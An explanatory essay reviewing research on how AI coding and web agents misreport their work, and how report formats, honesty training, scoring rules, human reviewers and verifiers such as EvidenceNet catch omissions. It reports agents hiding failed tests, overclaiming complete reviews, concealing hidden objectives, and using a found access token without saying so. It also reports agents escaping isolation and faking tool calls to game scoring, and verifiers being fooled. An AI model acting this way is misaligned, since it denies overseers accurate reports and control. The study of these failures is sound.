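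One agent, working on the web framework Django, found that with certain custom user models, a password change followed by a request from another device would cause a server error instead of an ordinary logout. Its reports never conveyed this condition, although in the last stage it was instructed to assess the remaining risk. The researchers' questions came from the full record, so the questioner already knew what to ask about. A developer who has only the report wouldn't think to ask about logins on a second device. The questions in fixed fields can be written without knowing the answers, but they are about risks in general.

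Models can also identify their own false statements to some extent. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used models whose developers had trained them to censor topics politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally answered correctly, which shows that they had the relevant knowledge. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models to classify their own answers to 90 questions on these topics as true or false. The models did this nearly as well as an uncensored model, which served as the upper limit.

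This suggests checking whether a report is true in a separate step from writing it. A model that writes a false answer may still mark it as false when asked only whether it is true. But the method works only on false statements that conflict with something the model knows. If an agent's tests all passed because they checked the wrong thing, the agent doesn't know its report is false and would honestly confirm it.

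Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether training can make a model more willing to admit things. They wrote two short dialogues for each of 385 school-level questions, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 dialogues, none of which involved secrets, tools or long tasks.

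They then gave the model four tasks of 20 to 150 turns. Besides the user's request, its instructions contained a hidden objective that it had to keep confidential. For example, while booking flights for conference visitors, it had to choose only American Airlines flights, although they were far more expensive. In control runs it had no hidden objective. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and a statement that it did not.

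They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of admissions that were true. The untrained model denied everything and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 on average and falsely admitted a hidden objective in at most 1 percent of control runs. When asked follow-up questions, it revealed 28 to 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

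So the habit of admitting wrong answers to school questions carried over to a very different kind of admission. This is encouraging for required fields, because a vendor might not need training examples for every kind of failure. There are two reasons for caution:

- **The model admitted its instructions, not its actions.** It completed the hidden objective in only 45 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task, but the training led it to admit having the objective whether or not it had carried it out. A "failed" field asks about what happened.
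- **The hidden objective was written in the model's instructions.** To admit it, the model only had to repeat text that it had in front of it. An untested requirement is not written down anywhere, so the agent has to work out that it is missing.

Interrogation also worked best when it began with a tightly constrained choice and moved on to open questions. A work report could do the same by asking "Did any check fail on the final version, yes or no?" before asking for a description. The trained model was less ready to admit that its behaviour could cause harm than that it had hidden goals, partly because some of the objectives were undesirable without being obviously harmful. So "Which checks did not pass?" is probably a safer field label than "What did you do wrong?"

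### Instructions in a rules file

Teams mostly tell agents what to report through instruction files, so a format works only as well as agents follow those files. Dhuri ran four agents on small web projects with his rules file, with a neutral file of similar length, and with no file. He gave each final message a point each for stating what the task authorised, what the agent had done and what it had checked. Messages averaged 1.89 out of 3 with the rules file, 1.86 with the neutral file and 1.76 with no file. The rules file contained no rule about reports, so the experiment didn't test a mandated format, but it does show that general rules about careful engineering don't improve reports by themselves.

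The file also led to Codex's 11 over-claims, described earlier. Codex added its requirement because of a rule that any operation a client might repeat must have an idempotency key. Another rule required agents to implement exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't mention such keys on the routes in question. Three agents followed the task, while Codex followed the key rule and rejected requests without a key. Codex's reading is defensible, since the file also required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0 percent without the file to 67.7 percent with it. In the same projects, no agent over-claimed without a file or with the neutral one.

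In all four projects involved, Codex said in its first message that the endpoint now required a key. But it presented the key as a feature, so a developer skimming the message could easily miss that Codex had made a choice. Under "alternatives discarded", Codex would have had to write something like "Leaving the key out, as the task does not mention it". That entry would have added no new fact about the code, but it would have shown the developer that there was a decision to overrule.

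In nine runs, another agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, used an access token that it had found in the project. In three of those runs, its final message did not mention this at all.

General appeals to honesty also seem weak. Casademunt and colleagues tried instructions such as "Be completely honest. Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information." Three other methods produced truthful answers most reliably: showing the model examples of truthful answers, training it on general honesty data, and having it continue plain text outside the usual chat format.

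### Scoring a report

To train agents to fill in reports well, developers need a way to score completed reports. A good test of a scoring rule is to apply it to an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of the same work and see whether the faithful one scores highest. Adding a report that omits the relevant information also helps, since the format is meant to prevent omissions.

In the payment example, the record contains three facts that the developer would want: the refund test fails, the integration test never ran, and turning retries off loses sales. The four reports could be:

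- **Overstated:** "All payment tests pass, and the provider ignores repeats." The first claim is false and the second has no support.
- **Silent:** "Retries now carry an idempotency key."
- **Faithful:** the four good entries from the payment example, which contain all three facts.
- **Over-hedged:** the same entries plus twelve remote doubts.

| Scoring rule | Overstated | Silent | Faithful | Over-hedged |
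|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 point for each unfaithful claim | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also gain 1 for each of the three facts | −2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Also lose 0.2 for each needless doubt | −2 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

The first rule gives the silent report the same score as the faithful one, but in practice it would favour the silent one because graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks 3 percent of true claims as unfaithful, a faithful report with ten claims loses 0.3 points on average, while the silent report with one claim loses 0.03. An agent would therefore score best by claiming as little as possible. The second rule removes that advantage but does not penalise over-hedging. Only the third rule scores the faithful report above all the others.

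The third rule needs a list of the facts that the report should contain. For failed and skipped checks, a program can take the list from the log. For everything else, developers could use the question-based score from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, which would reward agents for informing the reader. But when people reviewed the questions, they found that some reference answers demanded exact commands, import names or line numbers that the question didn't really call for. An agent trained on such scores would learn to fill its reports with these details.

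Comparing the agent's claim of success with the task's outcome is simpler, but it is a poor way to score reports. Yang and colleagues point out that even when a task succeeds, the report may misdescribe the results, the files or why the fix works.

Scoring agents on the work itself can also penalize honest reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents reviewed files in which evaluators had planted defects. Runs whose reports admitted incomplete coverage missed 77 percent of the defects, while runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent. Some of the difference arises because admissions were more common in a scenario whose defects were hard to find. If developers scored only the defects found, the honest runs would on average rank below the dishonest ones. A grader who saw only the final reports might also rank the honest runs lower, because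 a review that claims to be complete looks better than one that admits to gaps.

### Training against an imperfect checker

Even with a sound scoring rule, the checker will miss some bad entries. Mason and Anand prove a result about the extreme case, in which the reviewer sees only text and checking takes more effort than the reviewer can give. In their example, a model is asked what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should answer if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. But a plausible answer looks the same to the reviewer in both cases and gets the same reward, so the model can't learn to answer in one case and abstain in the other. The proof applies to reviewers with a fixed limit on checking per answer, and training staff can sometimes check more thoroughly. They can also check entries such as "not run" against the log. But the log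 can't settle a claim like "The provider ignores the repeat", so the result applies there unless somebody runs the integration test.

Penalties for false entries may push a model towards evasive ones, and the developers may not notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 repairs that each leave one test failing. In 60 reports, it falsely enters "none" under "failed". In 20, it enters something true but evasive, such as "an existing issue in a related area", and in the other 20 it names the test. A program that compares entries with the log flags the 60 false ones, and developers train the model on the remaining 40 reports. If the model learns to imitate these exactly, half of its reports will name the test and half will be evasive. The share of reports that hide the failure falls from 80 to 50 percent, but the share that the program flags falls from 60 percent to zero, so the developers may believe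 that they have solved the problem. If their reviewers also prefer reassuring entries, more than half of the reports will be evasive.

Agents may also tamper with the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game the scoring of a security test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* recounts that the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An execution log can be used to check a report only if the agent cannot write to it. Dhuri's study based every verdict on records that the agents could not change.

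OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. In the file reviews, the GPT-5.6 models, which were released after this change, claimed a complete review in 48 percent of their incomplete runs. Their reports were misleading in 94 percent of those runs, counting those that didn't mention the omission. This doesn't prove that the training failed, since nobody knows how the models would have behaved without it. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it stopped early on a task that was possible but long.

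According to The Decoder, OpenAI is also experimenting with "confessions", in which the model writes a separate note after its answer and admits if it made something up or was unsure. During training, developers can score the note only for accuracy and the work only for correctness. An agent that confessed to the failing refund test would then lose no points beyond those it had already lost for the failure. But if developers used the confession to find faults and mark the repair down, the agent would again gain by leaving the refund test out.

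## Experiments with people who read reports

Whether a required field improves a reviewer's decision depends on how people read entries that are blank, vague or long. Economists have studied this with laboratory games in which a sender learns a secret number and a receiver tries to guess it. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, but the sender earns more when the guess is high, so a sender with a low number has a reason to hide it. These games are very different from reading a coding agent's summary, but they let researchers compare the reader's conclusion with the correct one, which is hard to do with real reports.

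### Guesses after silence

In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders could reveal or withhold the number. They revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, whereas unraveling would have led them to reveal every number except the lowest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers. Senders seem to have expected this, since their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

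*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports on a similar game. In one version, 78 people played 15 rounds with numbers from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and the sender could either state the exact number or say nothing. Senders hardly ever disclosed a 0 or a 1, but they disclosed a 2 in 40 percent of cases and a 3 or more in over 80 percent. When senders said nothing, the number averaged about 1.25, while receivers guessed about 1.65.

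A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would have guessed 2.5, so on average people went about two thirds of the way from the naive guess to the right one. In the earlier example of an agent that reports passes and omits failures, the naive estimate of a defect was 0.30 and the correct one 0.52. A developer who made the same partial correction would say about 0.45. But few developers would give that estimate, because the receivers' guesses formed two clusters, one near the correct value and one at exactly 2.5. Some developers would probably realize that an unmentioned result may be a failure, and others would accept every repair.

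The players also saw the true number after every round, an advantage that developers lack, and the receivers became more sceptical over time. A developer who merges a repair after reading a report that omits something learns what the agent left out only if the bug surfaces, perhaps weeks later.

### Vague but true answers

Deversi and colleagues had another 80 people play a version in which the sender could state any range that contained the number. A sender with a 2 could say "between 2 and 5". A sceptical receiver takes such a range at its lowest value, as Grossman's apple buyers do, while a naive one takes the middle. The researchers' model predicts the following messages when a fair number of receivers are naive:

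| Secret number | Message if ranges are allowed | Naive guess | Message if only exact numbers are allowed | Naive guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 2.5 | Nothing | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | Nothing | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Real senders' most common message for each number matched the model, except for the number 1, where they kept quiet more often than they sent a range. On average, receivers who saw a range or silence guessed a quarter of the way up from the lowest possible value, but the true number was only about an eighth of the way up.

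The researchers classified 57 percent of receivers as sophisticated, because they hardly ever chose the middle of a range, and the rest as naive. With that mix, the average error in the model is about 0.54 when senders may use ranges and 0.38 when they may not. Naive receivers do better without ranges because senders can then mislead them only by staying silent. Sophisticated receivers do slightly worse because silence could then mean 0 or 1, whereas they could always work out the number from a range.

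The data only partly support the prediction. Naive receivers made significantly smaller mistakes when senders had to be exact, but across all receivers and rounds the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers kept only the 70 percent of rounds in which the sender played the best strategy, but they chose that restriction after seeing the results. A few odd rounds also affected the results, including 12 in which a sender with a 5, the best possible number, said nothing. Eleven of those 12 were in the version with exact numbers.

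A vague report entry might be "At least 38 of the 42 payment tests pass". A naive developer would assume about 40, and a sceptical one 38. Every receiver in the experiment read an exact number correctly, so the format should require one. However, senders in the game disclosed something in only 51.5 percent of rounds when they could not be vague, compared with 75 percent when they could. A mandated format forbids silence as well as vagueness, so it might avoid this drop, although neither version of the game tested such a rule. Deversi and colleagues mention a milder rule from Stiftung Warentest, a German organisation that tests consumer products. A company may advertise a summary grade such as "very good" only if it also gives the precise mark. Under a similar rule, an agent could write "the tests look fine" if it also gave the count. Neither rule helps with an entry like "Behaviour under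 unusual production conditions", which contains no number.

### True but complicated answers

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, came closer to a mandated format, because their senders had to report truthfully in every round. Senders chose only the length of the report, from 1 to 20. The computer then displayed the secret number, which was between 1 and 10, as that many whole numbers adding up to it. With a length of four, a 3 might appear as 8, −4, −7 and 6. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess it. The 294 players each took both roles over 30 rounds and saw the true number after each round.

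If receivers were sceptical enough, every sender with a secret number above 1 would choose a short report, for the same reason that Grossman's sellers label their boxes. But senders used five numbers or fewer less than half the time. Over 72 percent of reports contained 15 numbers or more when the secret number was 1 or 2, and over 72 percent contained five or fewer when it was 9 or 10. Hiding low numbers helped senders. Receivers guessed too high by an average of 1.18 when the secret number was 1 and 0.94 when it was 2. By the researchers' measure, a sender with a 2 did about 71 percent better than if receivers had always known the number.

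Most of the receivers understood why reports were long. After the game, the researchers asked the players for the average true number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The players said 2.5, but the answer was 3.6, so they were more suspicious than they needed to be. Yet when they had such a report in front of them, they guessed 4.2 on average.

Receivers guessed too high partly because they trusted their own arithmetic too much. Suppose a receiver quickly adds up 20 numbers and gets 7. Senders rarely hid a 7 behind a long report, so he should suspect that he has made a mistake and guess lower. If he is sure of his sum, he will guess 7. In a separate test, about a third of the players overestimated how many such sums they had got right, and their guesses were also further above the true number. The researchers built a model of the receivers' guesses. Naivety alone, at the level they measured,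 could not explain why people guessed too high on middling numbers, but naivety and overconfidence together could.

Experience helped less in this game than in Jin and colleagues' earlier one, where senders could stay silent. In that game, immediate and repeated feedback brought players close to full disclosure. In this one, the receivers' mistakes shrank over the 30 rounds, but they still guessed too high in the second half, and senders with low numbers made their reports longer as the game went on.

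An agent can put a reader in the same position without writing anything false. It could paste the full output of 42 tests under "failed", or give separate counts for nine groups of tests that the reader has to add up. A developer who skims the output and sees no failure should allow for having missed one, but this experiment suggests that he won't allow enough. The format should therefore require the result itself in that field, "1 of 42 failed: refund rounding", with the full output attached. It is also safer to have a program calculate the number of failures than to rely on a sceptical developer to subtract one total from another, as in the earlier example.

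The game exaggerates the case against long reports, because its long reports contained no more information than its short ones. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, the longest summary also conveyed the most omitted facts, though its readers were models, which don't get tired of adding up numbers. A long report in the game was also a sign of a bad result, because senders chose the length deliberately. If a coding agent writes long entries whatever the result, a long entry is no reason for suspicion, and the developer's only problem is finding the refund test in it.

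### Reviewing what a web agent did

A developer has to judge a whole piece of work rather than a single number. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people doing this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent can operate a web browser, run code and handle files. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents. Magentic-UI displays a trace of the work that combines screenshots with the agent's own description of each step, so, unlike an execution log, the trace is only partly an independent record.

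In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could watch, intervene and try again, but one of nine completed attempts was wrong on the pizza task, five of ten on the recipe task, and ten of twelve on the aquarium task.

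In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price, and only two participants noticed. The researchers did not count this assumption as an error unless the participant had specified otherwise. In the four-field format, the estimate would go under "not verified", and the possibility that the family lived in Washington State would go under "alternatives discarded".

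Participants who noticed a problem did not always check it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and trusted the result anyway. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant read that three items were added to the cart and believed it, though the cart contained two. A required field can draw the reader's attention to such problems, but someone still has to act on them.

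### Three ways to summarise the same work

For the next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote three kinds of summary for finished tasks and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of the twelve participants had taken part in the first study. One summary was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, and another was a short text with links to screenshots as citations. The third, called the specification, is the closest to a mandated report format. It listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. If the task was to find a train ticket for a Friday, for example, one requirement would be that the search covered Friday trains. Participants could open the full trace with any of the summaries.

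| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 15, 12 and 9 correct judgements out of 23. The gap of six judgements between the specification and the flowchart is weak evidence, and each summary came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants could also answer that there was insufficient information, and the researchers decided which tasks to accept that answer for before analysing the results.

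Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited the right page but not whether it found what it needed there. A "checked" field that only lists actions, such as "ran the payment tests, reviewed the retry code, inspected the provider's documentation", could have the same effect. An entry for each requirement of the task makes it easier to see which ones lack evidence.

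The specification also took longest to use. Participants complained that it lacked context, and they went back to the full trace eight times with it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. This inconvenience may partly explain its higher accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying whether being cut off from the process makes people think harder. If it does, making the format easier to use could remove some of the benefit.

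### Requirements, assumptions and green ticks

The final study tested an improved specification against the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with each interface, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. In the new format, a green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Participants in the previous study had asked for unknown and contradicted requirements to be marked separately. The yes-or-no verdict for checking agents described earlier combines the two. Each requirement and assumption had links to the relevant parts of the trace, and a line at the top gave the number of requirements in each category.

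Participants judged 77 percent of the answers correctly with the new format and 73 percent with the ordinary trace. With 48 judgements for each, that is a difference of two judgements. The published percentages and average ratings also make it possible to work out where the two came from:

| | Ordinary trace | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
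| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The format did not help participants catch any more errors. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the format only because participants accepted two right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

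Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the format, but the uncertainty is large. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effect sizes, meaning the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the data. The effect on time was −0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no time saved. The rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer had an effect size of 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. This interval barely excludes zero, and the estimate comes from only 11 judgements on each side.

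If the rise in confidence is real, it matters more than the average suggests. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted wrong answers than right ones, so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have caught a fair number of the mistakes. With the new format, they were about equally confident in both cases, so their doubts no longer helped identify mistakes.

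The researchers suspect that the green ticks raised participants' confidence. They filled in the format by hand, following the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick next to it. A tick meant only that the agent believed it had met the requirement, but it looked like the result of an inspection. One participant said the check mark made the system seem "100% confident". Another accepted the results because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. The researchers did not test a version without ticks, so their explanation remains a guess. The format also differed from the ordinary trace in several other ways, including the links and highlighted passages, any of which could have raised confidence.

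In the payment example, the requirement would be that a customer is charged only once. An agent whose tests pass against a mock provider might well mark this with a green tick, when a yellow question mark would be accurate. A team could reserve the tick for requirements that an independent record supports and use a plainer mark, such as "agent reports met", for the others. It is unclear whether busy reviewers would notice the difference.

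Participants also tended to check what was easy. Most verified things like the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, but missed an error elsewhere in the work. One participant was glad to have the requirements but expected to check only some of them in everyday use because there would be too many. A long "checked" field could encourage people to favor the easy checks. For example, a developer might rerun the unit tests, see 41 of 42 pass as reported, and trust the rest of the report.

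The study may understate both the benefits and the risks. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they would never put in that much effort in everyday life. Someone who reads the report for 20 seconds might gain more from a red cross than these participants did, or lose more from a false green tick. The researchers also wrote the entries by hand. An agent that filled in the format itself would make mistakes that they did not, and it might leave out requirements altogether. The tasks were questions with one right answer, unlike most software repairs.

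### What the agent looked for and did not find

Six of the twelve participants in the comparison of summaries wanted to know more about what the agent had failed to find and why. One would have ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find, while the other two summaries conveyed unfounded confidence. Another objected that citations make reviewers follow the agent's own route through the web, so they can't tell what other sources would have shown.

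The same concern came up in the final study, where every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and three wondered whether it had overlooked better sources. One said he could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. Auditors face the same difficulty with the "not verified" field.

A failed search is easier to verify than most entries in that field, because the log shows where the agent looked. The entry is more useful if it names those places. A reader who sees "Youth price not found on the admissions page or in the ticket shop, so I used an estimate" can work out where else to look. If a coding agent writes "No password for the provider's test server in the project's settings or documentation", the developer may know that a colleague has it.

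Two of the twelve participants in the final study became suspicious when the list of assumptions was short or empty, because they thought the overview was probably missing something. A sceptical reader should treat a blank required field the same way, and this is one of the few signs in these studies that people do. However, this evidence comes from only two people, who worked for a technology company and had been asked to look for errors.

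Participants valued seeing the agent's assumptions. Three of them disagreed with an assumption and would have changed it if the task had been their own. In one task the agent had chosen the most common dog breed when others were possible, and a participant liked seeing that choice spelled out. Accuracy scores can't capture the value of disclosing such a choice, because the choice wasn't wrong. They also can't capture the value of listing "alternatives discarded".

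### Claims that nobody marked as doubtful

Listing doubts about some claims may also change how people read the others. Pennycook and colleagues, in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), found that warnings on some news headlines raised readers' belief in the headlines that had none. A "not verified" field could likewise raise readers' belief in the rest of a work report. If the agent lists the integration test as not run, the developer may assume everything else was verified, including the claim that the public interface is unchanged.

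Some extra trust in the unlisted claims is justified. Suppose 20 percent of an agent's claims are wrong, and it lists half of the wrong claims as unverified along with 5 percent of the right ones. Of every 100 claims, 10 wrong ones and 76 right ones stay off the list, so the chance that an unlisted claim is wrong drops from 20 to about 12 percent. If the developer believes that the agent lists 90 percent of its wrong claims, he will put the chance at about 3 percent and trust the unlisted claims too much. If the list contains only remote doubts unrelated to which claims are wrong, the chance stays at 20 percent, and any extra trust is a mistake.

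Neither the disclosure games nor the Magentic-UI studies measured this effect. The confidence ratings in the final study could mean that people were reassured by the absence of a red cross, but green ticks could produce the same ratings. A direct test would give reviewers the same flawed report with and without a "not verified" list that omits the flaw, then ask how much they believe each claim that isn't on the list. Marking every listed requirement as met, unknown or contradicted would leave none of them unmarked, but it would not help with requirements the agent left out.

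## Experiments with programs and AI verifiers that check reports

In the Magentic-UI study, a green tick meant only that the agent had judged a requirement to be met. A program or a second AI model could check the work behind the tick before the developer sees the report. How much this helps depends on what the checker examines.

A form check confirms that each field contains an entry of the required kind. A record check compares the entry with the execution log or another source that the agent did not write. A support check determines whether the record, even if genuine, justifies the conclusion. If the payment agent wrote "Integration test: passed", the entry would pass a form check but fail a record check, because the log contains no such test. "The provider ignores repeated charges: 41 of 42 unit tests pass" would pass both, since the 41 passes are real. Only a support check would find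 that the tests ran against a mock instead of the provider.

### Checking only the form

A check of a report's form can be mistaken for a check against the record of the work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives two examples of software that accepts an agent's report without running any tests. One is a short function that approves an agent's status message if it contains the text "tests: pass", whether or not the agent ran the tests. It would also approve "I never got to see tests: pass". The other treats a task as finished once the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no open tasks remain on its list, and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice.

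Romanchuk and Bondar call these examples schematic, so the examples don't show how common such code is. They also argue, again without data, that adding automated checks can make human review worse, because a reviewer with little time will look at whatever is quickest to read, and a green mark is much quicker to read than code. A mandated format would have this problem if its marks came from checks of form, because those marks would give no information about the work.

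### Records that the agent cannot write

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, built a system called EvidenceNet that keeps agents from declaring their own success. Its agents configure computer networks. Each one controls a single router, a device that forwards traffic, and cannot see the others. An agent can truthfully report that its router accepted a new setting while the network as a whole still doesn't work. EvidenceNet handles a task as follows:

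1. A completion contract lists the observations needed to establish each required property of the network. For each observation, it gives the router to query, the exact query, the result that counts as success, and a rule for when the result goes out of date.
2. The agents propose changes, and a program carries out those that each agent has the authority to make.
3. The system then runs every query in the contract. A trusted program, the evidence broker, writes the records, which contain the router, the command, the full output and the time. Nothing an agent writes can create or alter a record.
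4. A counter goes up after every successful configuration command. Any observation from before the latest change is therefore stale, and the system has to collect it again.
5. A gate compares the records with the contract. A record that is missing, stale, from the wrong router or unsatisfactory blocks completion. An AI verifier must also approve the evidence, but it cannot overrule a failed rule.

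If the gate refuses, the agents may get one attempt at a repair, after which the system collects all the evidence afresh.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the commands from 45 agent runs on three kinds of task and replayed them on fresh networks. A separate evaluator, hidden from the agents, found that 32 of the resulting networks met every requirement and 13 did not. EvidenceNet admitted all 32 and rejected all 13. A simpler method that used only the commands and their immediate results rejected all 45, because an accepted command doesn't prove that the network works. Likewise, an execution log shows what the agent did, but it shows whether the result works only if somebody checked after the last change.

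The researchers also tested evidence that looked satisfactory but had the wrong origin or age. They prepared 27 sets of records from three successful runs. Nine came from the wrong router, nine contained a record swapped for another, and nine dated from before a network fault. A method that judged only the content accepted all 27. The gate rejected all 27, with or without the AI verifier. The network did work in 18 of these cases, so accepting the evidence would have done no harm there. In the nine stale cases, the network had broken since the observation, much as code can break when an agent edits it after the last test run.

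For the payment module, a contract might require a record of someone sending the same charge twice to the provider's test server and seeing only one payment. Without the password there would be no such record, and the gate would block completion whatever the agent wrote. But if the contract required only that the unit tests run, the gate would admit the repair. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that EvidenceNet can admit incomplete work if the contract omits a requirement. Whoever writes the contract can therefore leave out a check, as an agent can when it writes a "not verified" list, but at least the contract's writer has no reason to make the agent's work look good.

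### Forms that are filled in correctly and still wrong

A dossier is the evidence that EvidenceNet collects for one decision. To test the AI verifiers alone, Zhang and colleagues took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. The altered copies contained an outdated snapshot, output from a command that the contract did not list, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device. Each defect was visible in the text, but the copies had the correct format and passed the gate, whose rules did not cover these defects.

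Two verifiers, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. Each judged every dossier three times and never changed its answer, so asking again or taking a majority vote would not have helped. A simple program with a rule for each of the four defects accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected the 24 altered ones.

This suggests that a correctly completed form can pass an AI verifier's check even when its contents contradict each other. It doesn't show that the form caused the verifiers' mistake, because they never saw the same evidence in ordinary prose. Neither model was among OpenAI's strongest in 2026, and a better one might have detected the contradictions. The comparison also favours the program, because the researchers wrote its rules for defects they had planted. A team should write rules for the problems it knows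 are common in its reports, though it can't do this for problems it hasn't thought of.

The experiments are small. They cover six tasks on simulated networks, and the 27 sets of bad records come from only three runs. Even if the 13 failures were independent, the gate could reject all of them and still wrongly admit up to about 20 percent of failures in general. The system also assumes that the broker and the routers are honest, so it hasn't been tested against forged observations.

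### When the record leaves something out

Checking a report against a record is only as reliable as the record itself. *Who Verifies the Tools?* found that misleading tool output leads agents to overclaim, and it also tested how such output affects AI verifiers. The tools belonged to a research assistant for a historical archive. When a user asked about documents from 1920, the search tool fetched at most 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772. Another tool printed that it had searched a document's full text after reading at most the first million characters.

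For one test, the experimenter wrote 30 false answers, such as a statement that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three verifiers judged whether the tool output supported each answer. With the original kind of wording, they accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments. When the output included the search limits, the true totals and which values were estimates, they rejected them in all 90. The clearer output sometimes also included warnings about what not to conclude, so the added facts may not account for all of the improvement. It helped much less when answers gave a document's number as the number of a scanned page. Three verifiers each judged ten such answers, and accepted them 18 times out of 30 with the original wording and 14 times out of 30 with the clearer one.

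The verifiers in the first case were not really careless. They had to say whether the output supported the answer, and it did. A further test used 46 false answers that agents had actually written, and varied both the question and the evidence. Two verifiers judged each answer, with these rates of wrong acceptance:

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
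|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking a better question helped only when combined with the facts, which produced part of the improvement on their own. If the payment project's test tool printed only "41 passed", a verifier that compared the log with an agent's claim of a clean run would approve the claim.

A team can look for such gaps in its own tools. The study includes a prompt for this, with which a coding agent compares each tool's behavior with the text it prints. Using the prompt, Codex and Claude Code reported twelve further problems in the archive system. They also found that the file search in Hermes, an open-source agent, cuts off matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

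### Checking a report claim by claim

Yang and colleagues, whose study of unfaithful reports appears above, turned their categories into an automatic checker called FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra the whole report and the record of the work that preceded it. The model picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the record, and marks it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

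They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already labelled. The published rates imply that 484 of these claims were unfaithful, and they give the following counts:

| | FaithDetector | Single question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |

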